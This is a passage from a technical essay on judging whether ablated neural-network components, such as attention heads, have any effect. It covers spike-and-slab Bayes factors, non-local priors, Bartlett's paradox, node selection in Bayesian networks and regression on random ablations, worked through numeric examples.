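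With a normal slab the Bayes factor has a short formula. If the true mean effect is zero, the estimate $\bar d$ varies around zero with variance $\mathrm{SE}^2$. If the true effect comes from a normal slab with standard deviation $\tau$, the estimate is that effect plus an independent sampling error, so it varies around zero with variance $\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2$. Dividing the second normal density by the first, at the observed $\bar d$, gives

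$$\mathrm{BF}=\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{SE}^2+\tau^2}\right).$$

The first factor is always below 1 and shrinks as the slab gets wider. It penalizes spreading probability over many effect sizes, most of which the data rule out. The second factor is at least 1 and grows with the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero.

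Heads A and B from the previous section both had a mean effect of 0.004 nats, with standard errors of 0.001 and 0.005. If the slab has a scale of 0.05 nats, a head with a nonzero effect has about a 95% chance of an effect between −0.1 and 0.1 nats. For head A, the penalty is about 1/50 and the second factor is about 2,970, so the data favour a nonzero effect by 59 to 1. For head B, the factors are about 1/10 and 1.37, and their product of 0.137 favours zero by 7.3 to 1. If zero and nonzero effects are equally likely beforehand, the inclusion probabilities are 98% for A and 12% for B. If only one head in ten is expected to have a nonzero effect, they are 87% and 1.5%.

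Head B's ratio of 7.3 to 1 favours zero over the slab as a whole, and most of the slab lies at effects much larger than 0.004. If the researcher compares zero with an effect of exactly 0.004, the data favour 0.004 by $e^{0.32}$, or 1.4 to 1. So the 400 prompts are evidence against effects of the size typical of the slab, but they barely help to distinguish zero from a very small effect. Reporting that "B probably has no effect", which neither the significance test nor the equivalence test could support, is fair only if small effects really are as rare as they are under the slab.

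The Bayes factor is also only as reliable as the standard error used to compute it. If head A's 10,000 prompts came from 20 templates, as in the earlier example, its standard error would rise to about 0.005, and the Bayes factor would change from 59 to 1 in favor of a nonzero effect to about 7 to 1 in favor of zero.

### What each prior calls zero

In 1988, Mitchell and Beauchamp used a spike at a single point and a flat slab between two limits. Scipione (1994), in *Bayesian Statistical Variable Selection*, describes how they treated the ratio of the spike's height to the slab's as adjustable, and suggests plotting each predictor's probability of being zero against that ratio. With a flat slab from −0.1 to 0.1, the results favour a nonzero effect for head A by 37 to 1 and a zero effect for head B by 12 to 1. Changing the slab's shape while keeping its width roughly the same makes only a modest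 difference.

George and McCulloch (1997) observe in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection* that, with enough data, a point spike will include any effect that isn't exactly zero, however small. Meehl and Cohen saw the same weakness in significance tests. If real heads almost never have a mean effect of exactly zero, the point spike is false for almost every head, and whether the data reject it depends mainly on the number of prompts. It can still be a good approximation until the number of prompts becomes large. Replacing the point with a narrow bell curve of scale 0.0001 nats changes head A's result only from 59 to 55, because the two are hard to distinguish with 10,000 prompts.

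George and McCulloch's own proposal, first published in 1993, makes the spike a narrow normal distribution on purpose. An effect from the spike is then small enough to ignore, without being zero. The user picks a threshold of practical significance and chooses the two variances, $v_0$ for the spike and $v_1$ for the slab, so that the densities cross there. The crossing point $t$ satisfies

$$t^2=\frac{\ln(v_1/v_0)}{1/v_0-1/v_1}.$$

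The densities of a spike with scale 0.005 and a slab with scale 0.05 cross at 0.0108 nats, close to the 0.01 margin used in the equivalence tests. George and McCulloch also suggest dividing the threshold by the number of included predictors when small changes add up, much as an engineer deleting 20 heads would divide the total allowed change among them.

To get the Bayes factor, the researcher replaces $\mathrm{SE}^2$ with $\mathrm{SE}^2+v_0$ in the spike's variance. The Bayes factor now favours a negligible effect by 7.2 to 1 for head A and 6.1 to 1 for head B. A's effect is probably nonzero and probably too small to matter, as the classical tests also found, so this result is consistent with the earlier 59 to 1.

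These odds are easy to misread because they would leave uncertainty about head A even if the size of its effect were known exactly. With unlimited prompts and a true effect of 0.004, the factor for A would level off at 7.3 to 1, because either distribution could have produced an effect of that size. Even an effect known to be exactly zero would get only 10 to 1. The remaining uncertainty about A therefore has little to do with how large its effect is. A researcher who wants the probability that the effect lies within a margin should compute it from the posterior distribution, as in the region of practical equivalence approach.

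The horseshoe prior drops the two-part mixture. It gives each effect a normal distribution with its own scale, $g\lambda$, where $g$ is shared by all the effects and $\lambda$ follows a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows both tiny and very large values. The resulting density has an infinitely tall peak at zero and heavy tails, so it pulls small, noisy estimates strongly towards zero and barely changes clear ones. With $g=0.005$, head A's estimate shrinks from 0.004 to 0.0037 and head B's to about 0.0015. Neither becomes zero, and because the prior is continuous, the researcher has no probability of exact zero to report. To get a yes or no, she has to add a cut-off. If she drops effects that shrink by more than half, she keeps A and drops B.

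Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non-local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, object to the ordinary slab for a different reason. A normal slab centred on zero is densest at zero, so the hypothesis that the head does something puts a good part of its probability on values that are hard to tell from nothing. Their non-local priors have a density that falls to zero at zero. The simplest, the normal-moment prior, multiplies the normal density by the square of the effect, $\theta$:

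$$p(\theta)=\frac{\theta^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\,e^{-\theta^2/2\tau^2}.$$

It has two humps, with peaks at $\pm\sqrt2\,\tau$. Datta, Shudde and Johnson (2025), in *Bayes Factors Based on Test Statistics and Non-Local Moment Prior Densities*, derive Bayes factors for a whole family of such priors, which includes the normal slab as its simplest member. For the normal-moment slab, with $k=\tau^2/(\mathrm{SE}^2+\tau^2)$, their formula reduces to

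$$\mathrm{BF}=\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}^2}{\mathrm{SE}^2+\tau^2}\right)^{3/2}\left(1+kz^2\right)e^{kz^2/2}.$$

At a scale of 0.05, this slab puts 0.2% of its probability on effects within 0.01 of zero, compared with 16% for the normal slab. Head A's estimate is four standard errors from zero, but the data now favour an effect of exactly zero by 2.5 to 1.

| Spike | Slab (scale 0.05) | Head A | Head B |
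|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | Normal | 59 to 1 for nonzero | 7.3 to 1 for zero |
| Normal, scale 0.005 | Normal | 7.2 to 1 for negligible | 6.1 to 1 for negligible |
| Exactly zero | Normal-moment | 2.5 to 1 for zero | 453 to 1 for zero |

The 453 to 1 ratio in favor of zero for head B is the most misleading figure in the table. The data are unchanged, and head B's 90% interval still runs from −0.004 to 0.012. The ratio is so high because the slab, which peaks at 0.071 nats, puts very little probability on effects inside that interval.

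Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, tested five priors, two with continuous spikes and three with point spikes, on simulated data with known effects. They generated 100 data sets of 40 observations, with nine independent predictors, of which three had an effect of 2, three had an effect of 0.2, and three had none. They counted a predictor as included if its inclusion probability exceeded 50%. Every prior included the strong effects in every data set. Depending on the prior, each weak effect was included in only 23 to 38 of the 100 data sets, and each predictor with no effect in 8 to 26. The two priors with the fewest false inclusions also missed the most weak effects.

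A weak effect in this simulation is a little over one standard error in size, not far from head B's 0.8. All five priors usually excluded such effects, so an inclusion probability below 50% is weak evidence that a component has no effect.

### Why a wide slab favours zero

When the slab is much wider than the standard error, the Bayes factor for any smooth slab is approximately

$$\mathrm{BF}\approx p(\bar d)\,\sqrt{2\pi}\,\mathrm{SE}\;e^{z^2/2},$$

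where $p(\bar d)$ is the height of the slab at the estimate. Only the height there matters. The normal-moment slab is low near zero because of its shape. A normal slab gets lower as it gets wider, since the total probability has to stay at one. A researcher who widens the slab to avoid committing herself about effect sizes is thus making a strong assumption against small ones.

| Scale of normal slab (nats) | Head A | Head B |
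|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 430 to 1 for nonzero | 1.2 to 1 for zero |
| 0.01 | 274 to 1 for nonzero | 1.7 to 1 for zero |
| 0.05 | 59 to 1 for nonzero | 7.3 to 1 for zero |
| 0.5 | 6.0 to 1 for nonzero | 73 to 1 for zero |
| 5 | 1.7 to 1 for zero | 726 to 1 for zero |

With a scale of 5, the Bayes factor favours zero even for head A. As the slab widens without limit, the Bayes factor in favour of zero grows without limit, whatever the data. *Bayes Factor Functions for Testing Partial Correlation Coefficients* (Datta, 2025) traces this observation to Bartlett in 1957. It is called Bartlett's paradox, Lindley's paradox or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. A scale of 5 nats means that removing one head would typically multiply or divide the correct token's probability by something like 100. Nobody believes an ordinary head has that large an effect, so the last row of the table shows only that zero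 is a better guess than an absurd alternative.

The paradox also appears if the slab stays fixed and the sample grows. Suppose a head's estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant in an ordinary test ($p=0.012$). With 10,000 prompts and the slab at 0.05, the Bayes factor favours zero by 2.2 to 1. With a million prompts and the same $p$-value, it favours zero by 22 to 1. The estimated effect in the second case is only 0.00025 nats, and zero predicts such a small value better than a slab that puts most of its probability on much larger effects. The two results are compatible because the $p$-value measures the estimate's distance from zero in standard errors, while the Bayes factor compares how well zero and the slab predicted the estimate.

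Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017) propose "cake priors" in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*. These are designed to allow very wide slabs without this result. For ablations, choosing a realistic slab width seems simpler, because researchers usually have some idea of how large an effect one head can have.

### How fast evidence for zero builds up

Even with a sensible slab, evidence for zero accumulates slowly. The data favour zero most when the estimate is exactly 0.000. At a slab scale of 0.05, that estimate would favour zero by 10 to 1 with 400 prompts, 50 to 1 with 10,000, 100 to 1 with 40,000, and 1,000 to 1 with four million. Evidence for a real effect grows far faster. If head A had the same mean effect on 40,000 prompts, the odds for a nonzero effect, currently 59 to 1, would be almost 800 billion to 1.

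The formula explains the difference. When the null is true, $z$ stays around 1 in size regardless of the number of prompts, so only the penalty changes, and it shrinks in proportion to $\mathrm{SE}$, or $n^{-1/2}$. When the effect is nonzero, $z^2$ grows in proportion to $n$ and appears in an exponent. Every slab with positive density at zero (a "local" prior) has this imbalance. Johnson and Rossell conclude that local priors often can't provide strong evidence for a true null even in moderately large samples. Pramanik and Johnson (2022), in *Efficient Alternatives for Bayesian Hypothesis Tests in Psychology*, call this limitation ironic, since support for true nulls is a main selling point of Bayesian tests.

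Non-local priors largely remove the imbalance. With the normal-moment slab, the Bayes factor for an effect falls as $n^{-3/2}$ under a true null, so an estimate of exactly zero from 400 prompts favours zero by about 1,000 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, prove that the factor shrinks even faster, exponentially in $\sqrt n$, with inverse-moment priors, which are flatter still near zero.

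This gain makes small effects harder to detect. Salomond (2018), in *Testing un-separated hypotheses by estimating a distance*, simulated estimates whose true values approach zero as the sample grows, with 50,000 repetitions for each setting. In one series, the true value was $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard errors from zero, which is 4.3 when $n$ is 10,000. The test with a normal slab detected these effects, but the test with a normal-moment slab tended to select zero. In another series, the distance was $\sqrt{\ln n}$, or 3.0 standard errors at the same $n$, and the test with a normal slab also had difficulty detecting the effects. Head A, at 4 standard errors, lies between the two series, and Salomond's slabs were of roughly similar width relative to the noise. The disagreement about A in the first table is therefore typical of effects in this range.

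If a head's estimate stays at 0.004 as prompts accumulate, the evidence under the normal slab first moves the wrong way, peaking at 7.6 to 1 for zero at about 620 prompts. It then reverses and starts to favour nonzero at about 4,400. Under the normal-moment slab, it starts to favour nonzero only at about 11,200. At Head B's 400 prompts, the evidence for zero is still growing, which is one more reason not to take its 7.3 to 1 as showing that the head has no effect.

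Datta, Guha and colleagues warn that rates for very large samples can mislead about finite ones, so they also calculated how much probability each prior gives to the true hypothesis on average. The non-local priors gave it more once the slab was more than a few standard errors wide, as it is for both heads here. But when the effect is real, the average is over effects drawn from the slab being tested. A non-local slab contains hardly any small effects, so the average gives little weight to the cases where a non-local prior does worst. A non-local prior is a reasonable choice for confirming that a component does nothing, if missing minor effects is acceptable, but a poor one for deciding whether a minor effect exists.

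Salomond's solution is to test whether the effect's distance from zero exceeds a threshold that shrinks as the sample grows. In the simulations, the threshold was the larger of 1.96 and $\ln\ln n$ standard errors. The test detected both series of small effects but produced more false alarms. With a threshold of about two standard errors, however, it is very close to an ordinary significance test, and the sample size determines the margin. Salomond says that a researcher who knows what discrepancy is acceptable should use that knowledge to set the threshold instead, which again means choosing a margin for its purpose.

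### Choosing and reporting the slab

The slab should describe the effects that components of this kind have when they do something, so it is natural to base it on measurements of other components. Huang's randomly drawn heads in GPT-2 small had an average effect of 0.029 nats. A normal slab with that average size has a scale of about 0.036, so 0.05 is a plausible choice. The five heads that Huang selected as most influential, at 0.412 nats, would be very unlikely under a normal slab of scale 0.05. A Cauchy slab of the same scale allows for both kinds of head because its tails are much heavier. It gives about 47 to 1 for nonzero on head A and 9 to 1 for zero on head B. These results are close to the normal slab's because the two slabs have similar heights near 0.004.

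For a non-local slab, Datta, Shudde and Johnson recommend placing the peaks at an effect size the researcher has in mind. With peaks at ±0.01 nats, the data for head A favour a nonzero effect by 117 to 1, and the data for head B favour zero by only 2.9 to 1. If the peaks are farther out than about ±0.052 nats, the data for head A favour zero instead. The first table used a scale of 0.05, which puts the peaks at ±0.071 nats, larger than most heads' effects are likely to be.

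Readers will disagree about which slab to use, so it is better to report the Bayes factor over a range of slabs. Datta, Guha and colleagues call this a Bayes factor function. In their example, where 100 observations give an estimate one standard error from zero, the Bayes factor favors zero by about 3 to 1 if the slab peaks at 0.12 standard deviations, 20 to 1 if it peaks at 0.32, and about 150 to 1 if it peaks at 0.50. A reader can look up the Bayes factor for whatever effect size she finds plausible.

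The data for head A favour a nonzero effect by at least 10 to 1 for every normal slab with a scale between about 0.0007 and 0.3 nats, a range that covers any reasonable opinion. The data for head B never favour a nonzero effect under a normal slab centred on zero, because the estimate is less than one standard error from zero. But the odds in favour of zero reach 3 to 1 only for scales above 0.02 nats, and 10 to 1 only above 0.07, so someone who expects effects of about 0.01 nats learns almost nothing from B's 400 prompts about whether its effect is zero.

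If the researcher has to make a decision from the Bayes factor, she needs an "undecided" category between zero and nonzero. *On a generalizable approach for sample size determination in Bayesian t tests* uses a bound $b$. The test rejects the null if the Bayes factor for an effect exceeds $b$, rejects the alternative if it falls below $1/b$, and makes no decision in between. With $b=10$ and the slab at 0.05, head A counts as nonzero and head B as undecided. With $b=3$, B would count as zero. The researcher should therefore fix both the bound and the slab before running the ablations, as she would a margin.

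### Many components at once

A researcher who tests many components can estimate $\omega$ from them instead of picking it. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner treat $\omega$ as an inclusion rate shared by all the effects and give it a Beta prior. If that prior is uniform, finding that $m$ of $N$ effects belong to the slab updates it to $\mathrm{Beta}(1+m, 1+N-m)$. The prior odds that the next effect belongs to the slab are then $(1+m)$ to $(1+N-m)$.

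Suppose head A is one of 144 heads, the number in GPT-2 small, and that 5 of the others clearly have an effect while the rest clearly don't. Head A's prior odds of having an effect are then 6 to 139, and the Bayes factor of 59 raises its inclusion probability to only 72%, compared with 98% at equal prior odds. If 100 of the other heads had an effect, the probability would be over 99%.

This automatically corrects for the number of tests. With 10,000 prompts per head, a slab of 0.05 and equal prior odds, a head with no effect gets an inclusion probability above 50% if its estimate is more than 2.8 standard errors from zero. If all 144 heads have no effect, this produces about 0.7 false inclusions on average. With a shared rate, the lack of evidence for effects in the other heads lowers the prior odds to 1 in 144, which raises the threshold to 4.2 standard errors and reduces the expected number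 of false inclusions to about 0.004. When most heads are active, the shared rate instead reduces the evidence needed to include another.

Sharing a rate assumes that the components are alike before seeing the data. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner note that this may not hold in practice and allow each effect its own rate. A researcher who expects heads in the last layers to matter more for the task could give each group of layers its own rate. A shared rate also doesn't correct a badly chosen slab. If the slab is too wide, the minor heads all appear to have no effect, which lowers the estimated rate and makes the next minor head even less likely to be identified as having an effect.

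When the researcher ablates components in random combinations and fits one regression to all the results, each component's inclusion probability depends on which other components are in the model. Li, Golub and Lu (2026), in *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression*, describe two predictors that can stand in for each other. Each may have an inclusion probability of 50% even though the posterior probability that exactly one of them belongs in the model is 100%. Someone who reads the two figures separately would consider both predictors doubtful and miss that one of them must be included.

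## What an inclusion probability says about a network

The inclusion probabilities for heads A and B described the effects of components in a network that was already trained. Most published work on inclusion probabilities in neural networks instead puts the spike-and-slab prior on a network's nodes during training, so the probability measures whether the model needs a node in that position to fit the data. The two kinds of probability aren't interchangeable, because a node may have a large effect in a trained network even though the network could have learned its task without that node.

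### A prior on nodes during training

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2021), in *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give every node $j$ in layer $l$ an indicator $z_{lj}$, which equals 1 with prior probability $\lambda_l$. The indicator controls the node's incoming weights and bias as a group:

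$$w_{lj}\mid z_{lj}\;\sim\;(1-z_{lj})\,\delta_0+z_{lj}\,N(0,\sigma_0^2 I).$$

If the indicator is 0, the spike $\delta_0$ sets the whole group to exactly zero, and the node outputs the same value on every input. That value is 0 with the swish activation function, which they used for images. With the sigmoid function, which they used for regression, it is 0.5, so an "absent" node still adds a constant to the next layer.

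The exact posterior is impractical to compute, since 20 nodes already allow about a million combinations of indicators. Jantre and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Their family is "mean-field" (it treats the nodes as independent) and gives each node its own inclusion probability $\gamma_{lj}$. Gradient descent adjusts these probabilities together with the means and variances of the weights. An on/off indicator has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

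The training objective rewards fit and charges a price for every node. Setting its derivative with respect to one node's $\gamma$ to zero gives

$$\operatorname{logit}\gamma=\operatorname{logit}\lambda+G-C,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}\gamma$ is the log of the odds $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. $G$ is the amount by which the node raises the expected log-likelihood of the entire training set, given the current distribution over the other nodes. $C$ is the KL divergence of the node's weights from their slab.

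In practice, this probability works much like a yes-or-no test of whether a node's gain exceeds a threshold. Jantre and colleagues let $\lambda$ be as small as $10^{-50}$, which is not a defensible belief about nodes. At that value, a node has to gain 115 nats, plus $C$, to reach a probability of 50%. A gain 5 nats above this threshold gives a probability of 99.3%, and a gain 5 nats below it gives 0.7%. The 10 nats between these two cases amount to less than 0.0002 nats per image over the 60,000 training images of MNIST. A node can therefore improve the fit and still get a probability near zero because its gain is below the threshold.

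Jantre and colleagues prove that the method is consistent. As the data grow, the variational posterior concentrates on networks whose predictive distribution is close to the true one, provided that a sparse enough network can approximate the true function. The theorem covers only predictions, and reordering a network's nodes leaves its predictions unchanged, so the theorem can't guarantee that the method picks out particular nodes.

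Their experiments show how much the number of "needed" nodes depends on the prior. On simulated data, with two layers of 20 nodes, their method kept 7 nodes in the first layer and 1 in the second, with a test error of 1.19. A spike-and-slab prior on single weights kept 9 and 7, with an error of 1.28, and a horseshoe prior kept all 40, with an error of 1.24. A dense Bayesian network had an error of 1.16. The size of the network also depends on the slab. Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2023), in *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks*, kept the spike but replaced the normal slab with a horseshoe, which gave a smaller and more accurate network on MNIST.

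### The Neural Atom Prevalence pipeline

Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué (2026), in *Neural Feature Governance*, build on this method. Their pipeline, Neural Atom Prevalence, has four phases:

1. Train a dense network and prune its smallest weights, in five rounds that each remove 35%.
2. Train the spike-and-slab model on what is left. The indicators stay soft throughout, so no node drops out early.
3. Compute the most probable number of active nodes in each layer from the inclusion probabilities, and keep that many, starting with the most probable.
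4. Reset the kept nodes to their starting values and train again.

The third phase replaces the usual rule of keeping every node with an inclusion probability above 50%, which can leave a layer empty. If ten nodes each have an inclusion probability of 30%, the usual rule keeps none. The most probable number of active nodes is three, so Neural Atom Prevalence keeps three, even though they are no more probable than the seven it discards. A selected node therefore doesn't necessarily have a high probability of being needed.

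On MNIST, the pipeline kept 20 of the 400 nodes in the first layer and 43 of the 400 in the second, or about 8% of the total. Weight pruning removed only 20 nodes, and the spike-and-slab phase then removed 717. The resulting network was about 97% accurate, the same as with the original method of Jantre and colleagues, while a dense Bayesian network reached 99%. On the 10,000 test images, the smaller network made roughly 300 errors and the dense one roughly 100.

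This is good evidence that 63 nodes are enough to read digits with 97% accuracy, but weak evidence about the other 737, because the accuracy was measured after the selected network was retrained from its starting values. During retraining, the remaining nodes could have learned to do whatever the discarded ones had been doing.

### Why a node's probability is hard to interpret

The nodes in a layer are interchangeable before training. In one simulation, Jantre and colleagues generated data from a network with two hidden nodes and then trained a network with 20. Suppose exactly two nodes are needed. Any two of the 20 will do, and the prior treats all 20 alike, so under the exact posterior every node has an inclusion probability of 10%. These probabilities are correct, but they don't show which nodes a particular trained network uses.

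The mean-field approximation instead gives two nodes probabilities near 100% and the other 18 probabilities near zero. It treats the nodes as independent, so if it gave each one a probability of 10%, it would include exactly two nodes only 29% of the time and none 12% of the time. Concentrating on one of the 190 possible pairs brings it closer to the posterior, in the direction of KL divergence that the method minimises. Which pair gets the high probabilities depends on the random starting weights, so a second run with the same data and prior could move a node from near 0% to near 100%.

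Real networks have many such modes, and some fit worse than others. Ekwe and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may collapse to a suboptimal mode and misidentify the important nodes. They also say the consistency theorem shows convergence to the true posterior, which is more than it proves. On MNIST their network was overconfident, with its confidence and accuracy differing by about 10 percentage points on average, and they blame the mean-field approximation for this. Researchers can check the network's confidence in a digit against the correct label, but they can't check inclusion probabilities this way because no particular node is the correct one for a digit classifier to include.

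A pruned node may also have been useful before it was pruned. In Jantre and colleagues' MNIST run, test accuracy peaked while most of the nodes were still present and fell as the method removed them, ending about 2 points below the dense network. At least some of the removed nodes had evidently been contributing to accuracy. To find out what one of them did, a researcher would have to ablate it in the network as it was before pruning.

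Inclusion probabilities for single weights can be even further from effects. *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses a prior like George and McCulloch's, with a spike of scale $\tau_0$ and a slab of scale $\tau_1$. For a weight with posterior mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its inclusion probability $p$ satisfies

$$2\,(\operatorname{logit}p-\operatorname{logit}\pi)=(m^2+\sigma^2)\left(\frac1{\tau_0^2}-\frac1{\tau_1^2}\right)-\ln\frac{\tau_1^2}{\tau_0^2},$$

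where $\pi$ is the prior probability. Apart from the prior settings, only the size of the weight enters.

The toy network with two ReLU units shows how an inclusion probability can mislead. With scales of 0.1 and 1, even prior odds, and weights known exactly, unit B's outgoing weight of 3 gets an inclusion probability of practically 100%, even though B's effect is a structural zero. Unit A does affect the output, but its outgoing weight of 0.02 gets only 9%. Training under the prior would tend to shrink a useless weight like B's, but applying the formula to the weights of a finished network measures only their size.

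### Regressing the output on random ablations

For a network that is already trained, the prior belongs on the effects of its components, and the data come from ablations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed a regression that could carry such a prior, though they didn't use one. Their method, component attribution via regression (COAR), sets the parameters of a random subset of components to zero and records the model's output on one example. After many such runs, it fits

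$$f\approx b+\sum_i w_i k_i$$

by least squares, where $k_i$ is 1 if component $i$ was kept and 0 if it was ablated. The coefficient $w_i$ estimates how much the component adds to the output, averaged over random ablations of the others.

A component's regression coefficient differs from the effect of ablating that component alone. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues divided an image-recognition transformer into 82,944 components and ablated 5% of them at a time, in 200,000 random subsets. Each coefficient therefore describes what a component adds when about 4,000 others are also ablated. In all three of their image models, the regression's predictions for held-out subsets correlated better with the actual outputs than sums of single-ablation effects did.

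Later work applied similar regressions to language models, or to models that combine language with images:

- *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablates 75% of the heads at a time, 10,000 times per example, and fits an elastic net, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
- *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses 5,000 random subsets of 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compares the lasso, a penalised regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, with a model that includes interactions between heads.
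- *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that few heads matter for a task and that their effects add up, which lets it find them with fewer runs than ablating every head in turn.

A lasso coefficient of zero doesn't show that a component has no effect. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) fits a lasso for 1,152 heads to 200 random ablations. A lasso generally can't give more nonzero coefficients than it has measurements, so at least 952 heads would score zero even if every head mattered. The paper uses the scores only to rank heads and calls the additive model a heuristic, which is fair.

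A spike-and-slab prior on the coefficients would give each component an inclusion probability instead of a penalised score. No published work appears to apply this to the components of a trained language model.

### A small example

Suppose a researcher studies three heads, P, Q and R. P writes information that Q reads, so the two are useful only together, while R makes a small contribution by itself. On a fixed set of prompts, the average log-probability of the correct token, apart from a constant, is

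$$f=0.10\,k_Pk_Q+0.004\,k_R.$$

The researcher, who doesn't know this formula, runs all eight combinations of kept and ablated heads on the same prompts and fits the additive regression. Her coefficients are 0.05 for P, 0.05 for Q and 0.004 for R. The coefficients for P and Q are half the single-ablation effects because each head's partner is ablated in half of the runs. The regression's predictions are off by 0.025 nats, some too high and some too low.

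She then gives each coefficient a 50% prior probability of being exactly zero and a normal slab with a scale of 0.05. In general she would have to compute how well each of the eight possible sets of active heads predicts the outputs, then add up the probabilities of the sets that contain a given head. Here the heads are kept and ablated in a balanced way, so she can treat each coefficient separately and use the Bayes factor formula for a single effect. If she takes the residual to be random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, the standard error of each coefficient is

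$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{0.025}{\sqrt{8\times\tfrac14}}\approx0.018.$$

The $\tfrac14$ is the variance of an indicator that is 1 half the time.

| Head | Effect when ablated alone | Regression coefficient | Bayes factor | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.100 | 0.050 | 12 to 1 for nonzero | 92% |
| Q | 0.100 | 0.050 | 12 to 1 for nonzero | 92% |
| R | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.9 to 1 for zero | 25% |

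The prior also shrinks the estimates. A coefficient's posterior mean is its inclusion probability times its mean if it is active (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026, *LinearPFN*). For R, this is 0.0009 nats, less than a quarter of its actual effect.

### When the residual isn't noise

The 25% inclusion probability for R is far too low. In each of the four pairs of runs that differ only in R, the output changes by exactly 0.004. The same prompts and the same ablation always give the same output, apart from rounding error, so these changes show that R has a nonzero effect on these prompts. R's probability came out low because the regression treated the interaction between P and Q as random noise, which was large enough to hide R's effect.

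If the researcher ran each of the eight combinations 1,000 times and entered the results as 8,000 observations, each combination would give the same number every time. The repeats would add no information. Yet the calculated standard error would fall to 0.0006, and R's inclusion probability would rise from 25% to practically 100%. The higher probability happens to be right, but the repeats don't justify it.

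Inclusion probabilities are calibrated if about a quarter of the components given 25% have an effect, and likewise for other values. The usual formula assumes independent errors with a constant spread, but interactions needn't behave like that. If a researcher ablates each head with a probability of only 5%, the residual from heads P and Q is 0.09 nats in the 1 in 400 runs that remove both, and below 0.005 nats in all other runs. A sample of 200 runs has about a 60% chance of including no run that removes both. In such a sample, the residual would look tiny, and the standard errors would be far too small to cover the effect of removing both heads.

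A network with 144 heads has far too many combinations to run, so the researcher has to sample them. The interaction then causes a kind of sampling error, because a coefficient depends on which combinations she drew. She can estimate this error by resampling whole runs, which would make the probabilities more trustworthy as statements about a component's average effect over random ablations. More runs reduce the error in this average but do not shrink the interaction. If each run also used new prompts, variation between prompts would add ordinary sampling noise.

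Checking the fit on unseen combinations, as Shah and colleagues did, is worthwhile but not sensitive enough to detect the effects of minor components. In the example, the additive regression explains about 67% of the variance in the output, and R accounts for 0.2%, so a regression without R would predict almost equally well.

The more direct solution is to include the interactions in the model. With a term for P and Q together, the regression fits all eight runs exactly, so no residual error hides R's effect. But the number of possible models rises steeply with the number of components. Schiekiera and colleagues use a spike-and-slab prior on main effects and pairwise interactions. Ten predictors give them 55 candidate effects, and so about $3.6\times10^{16}$ possible models. For 144 heads there would be 10,440 candidate effects. They trained a transformer to estimate the inclusion probabilities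 directly from a dataset, but only for up to 30 predictors and for effect sizes typical of psychology.

Their prior also allows an interaction only if both of its main effects are active, so it would exclude a pair of components whose separate effects average out to zero but whose joint effect doesn't. Pairs may also not be enough for a deep network, where a behaviour can depend on three or more heads in sequence. Any interaction the model leaves out goes back into the residual.

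### Why a threshold on a relevance score is not enough

Given these difficulties, a researcher might prefer to compute a continuous score for each component and call the low scorers inactive. Automatic relevance determination, which David MacKay introduced for the inputs of Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s, provides such a score. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) analyses its modern form in Gaussian process regression, a method for fitting flexible functions. Each input gets a lengthscale, roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably along that input. The method chooses the lengthscales that make the observed data most probable. A long lengthscale means that the function is nearly flat along that input, so the reciprocal of the lengthscale serves as a relevance score. For ablations, each input would indicate whether a particular component was kept.

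The score of an irrelevant input gets small without reaching zero, like an estimate under the horseshoe prior. Cai calls this effective rather than exact sparsity. In Cai's example, with 120 observations and two inputs, the input that mattered had a lengthscale of about 1.7 and the irrelevant one about 140, giving relevance scores of 0.59 and 0.007. The method ranked the inputs correctly, but a score of 0.007 could belong to an input with no effect or to one with a very small effect. Cai considers the choice of cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Cutting at the largest gap between scores works if there is an obvious gap, which is least likely when many components have minor effects.

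A single score also doesn't show how well the data determine it. Heads A and B had inclusion probabilities of 98% and 12%, yet any threshold on the estimated effect would treat them alike. Sampling the lengthscales instead of optimising them would capture this uncertainty and give the probability that a relevance exceeds some level. Like the region of practical equivalence, this probability concerns a margin rather than exact zero.

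Relevance scores can also depend on where the optimisation starts, because the surface has several peaks. Cai recommends several restarts and more caution when they disagree. Spike-and-slab models fitted by variational inference have the same problem, as the 190 interchangeable pairs showed, so an inclusion probability improves on a relevance score only if the method that computes it explores more than one peak.

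Cai regards selection by inclusion probability as the most principled of the common rules. The usual 50% cut-off has a fixed meaning, which is that a selected input is more likely to be in the model than out. But computing inclusion probabilities requires a full spike-and-slab model, including choices about slabs and interactions. A less demanding rule is to add an artificial input known to be irrelevant and select only the inputs that clearly score higher. Cai finds this more defensible than a fixed cut-off.

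## The view that a component should be compared with others presumed to do nothing

A researcher can add an artificial input that she knows is irrelevant and compare the real inputs with it. Similarly, she can run an ablation procedure on components that presumably do nothing for the task, or on networks that can't contain the mechanism, and check whether the component in question scores higher. Their scores form a reference distribution. To use it, she doesn't have to judge how large an effect must be to matter, as she would to set a margin, or guess how large effects usually are, as she would to choose a slab.

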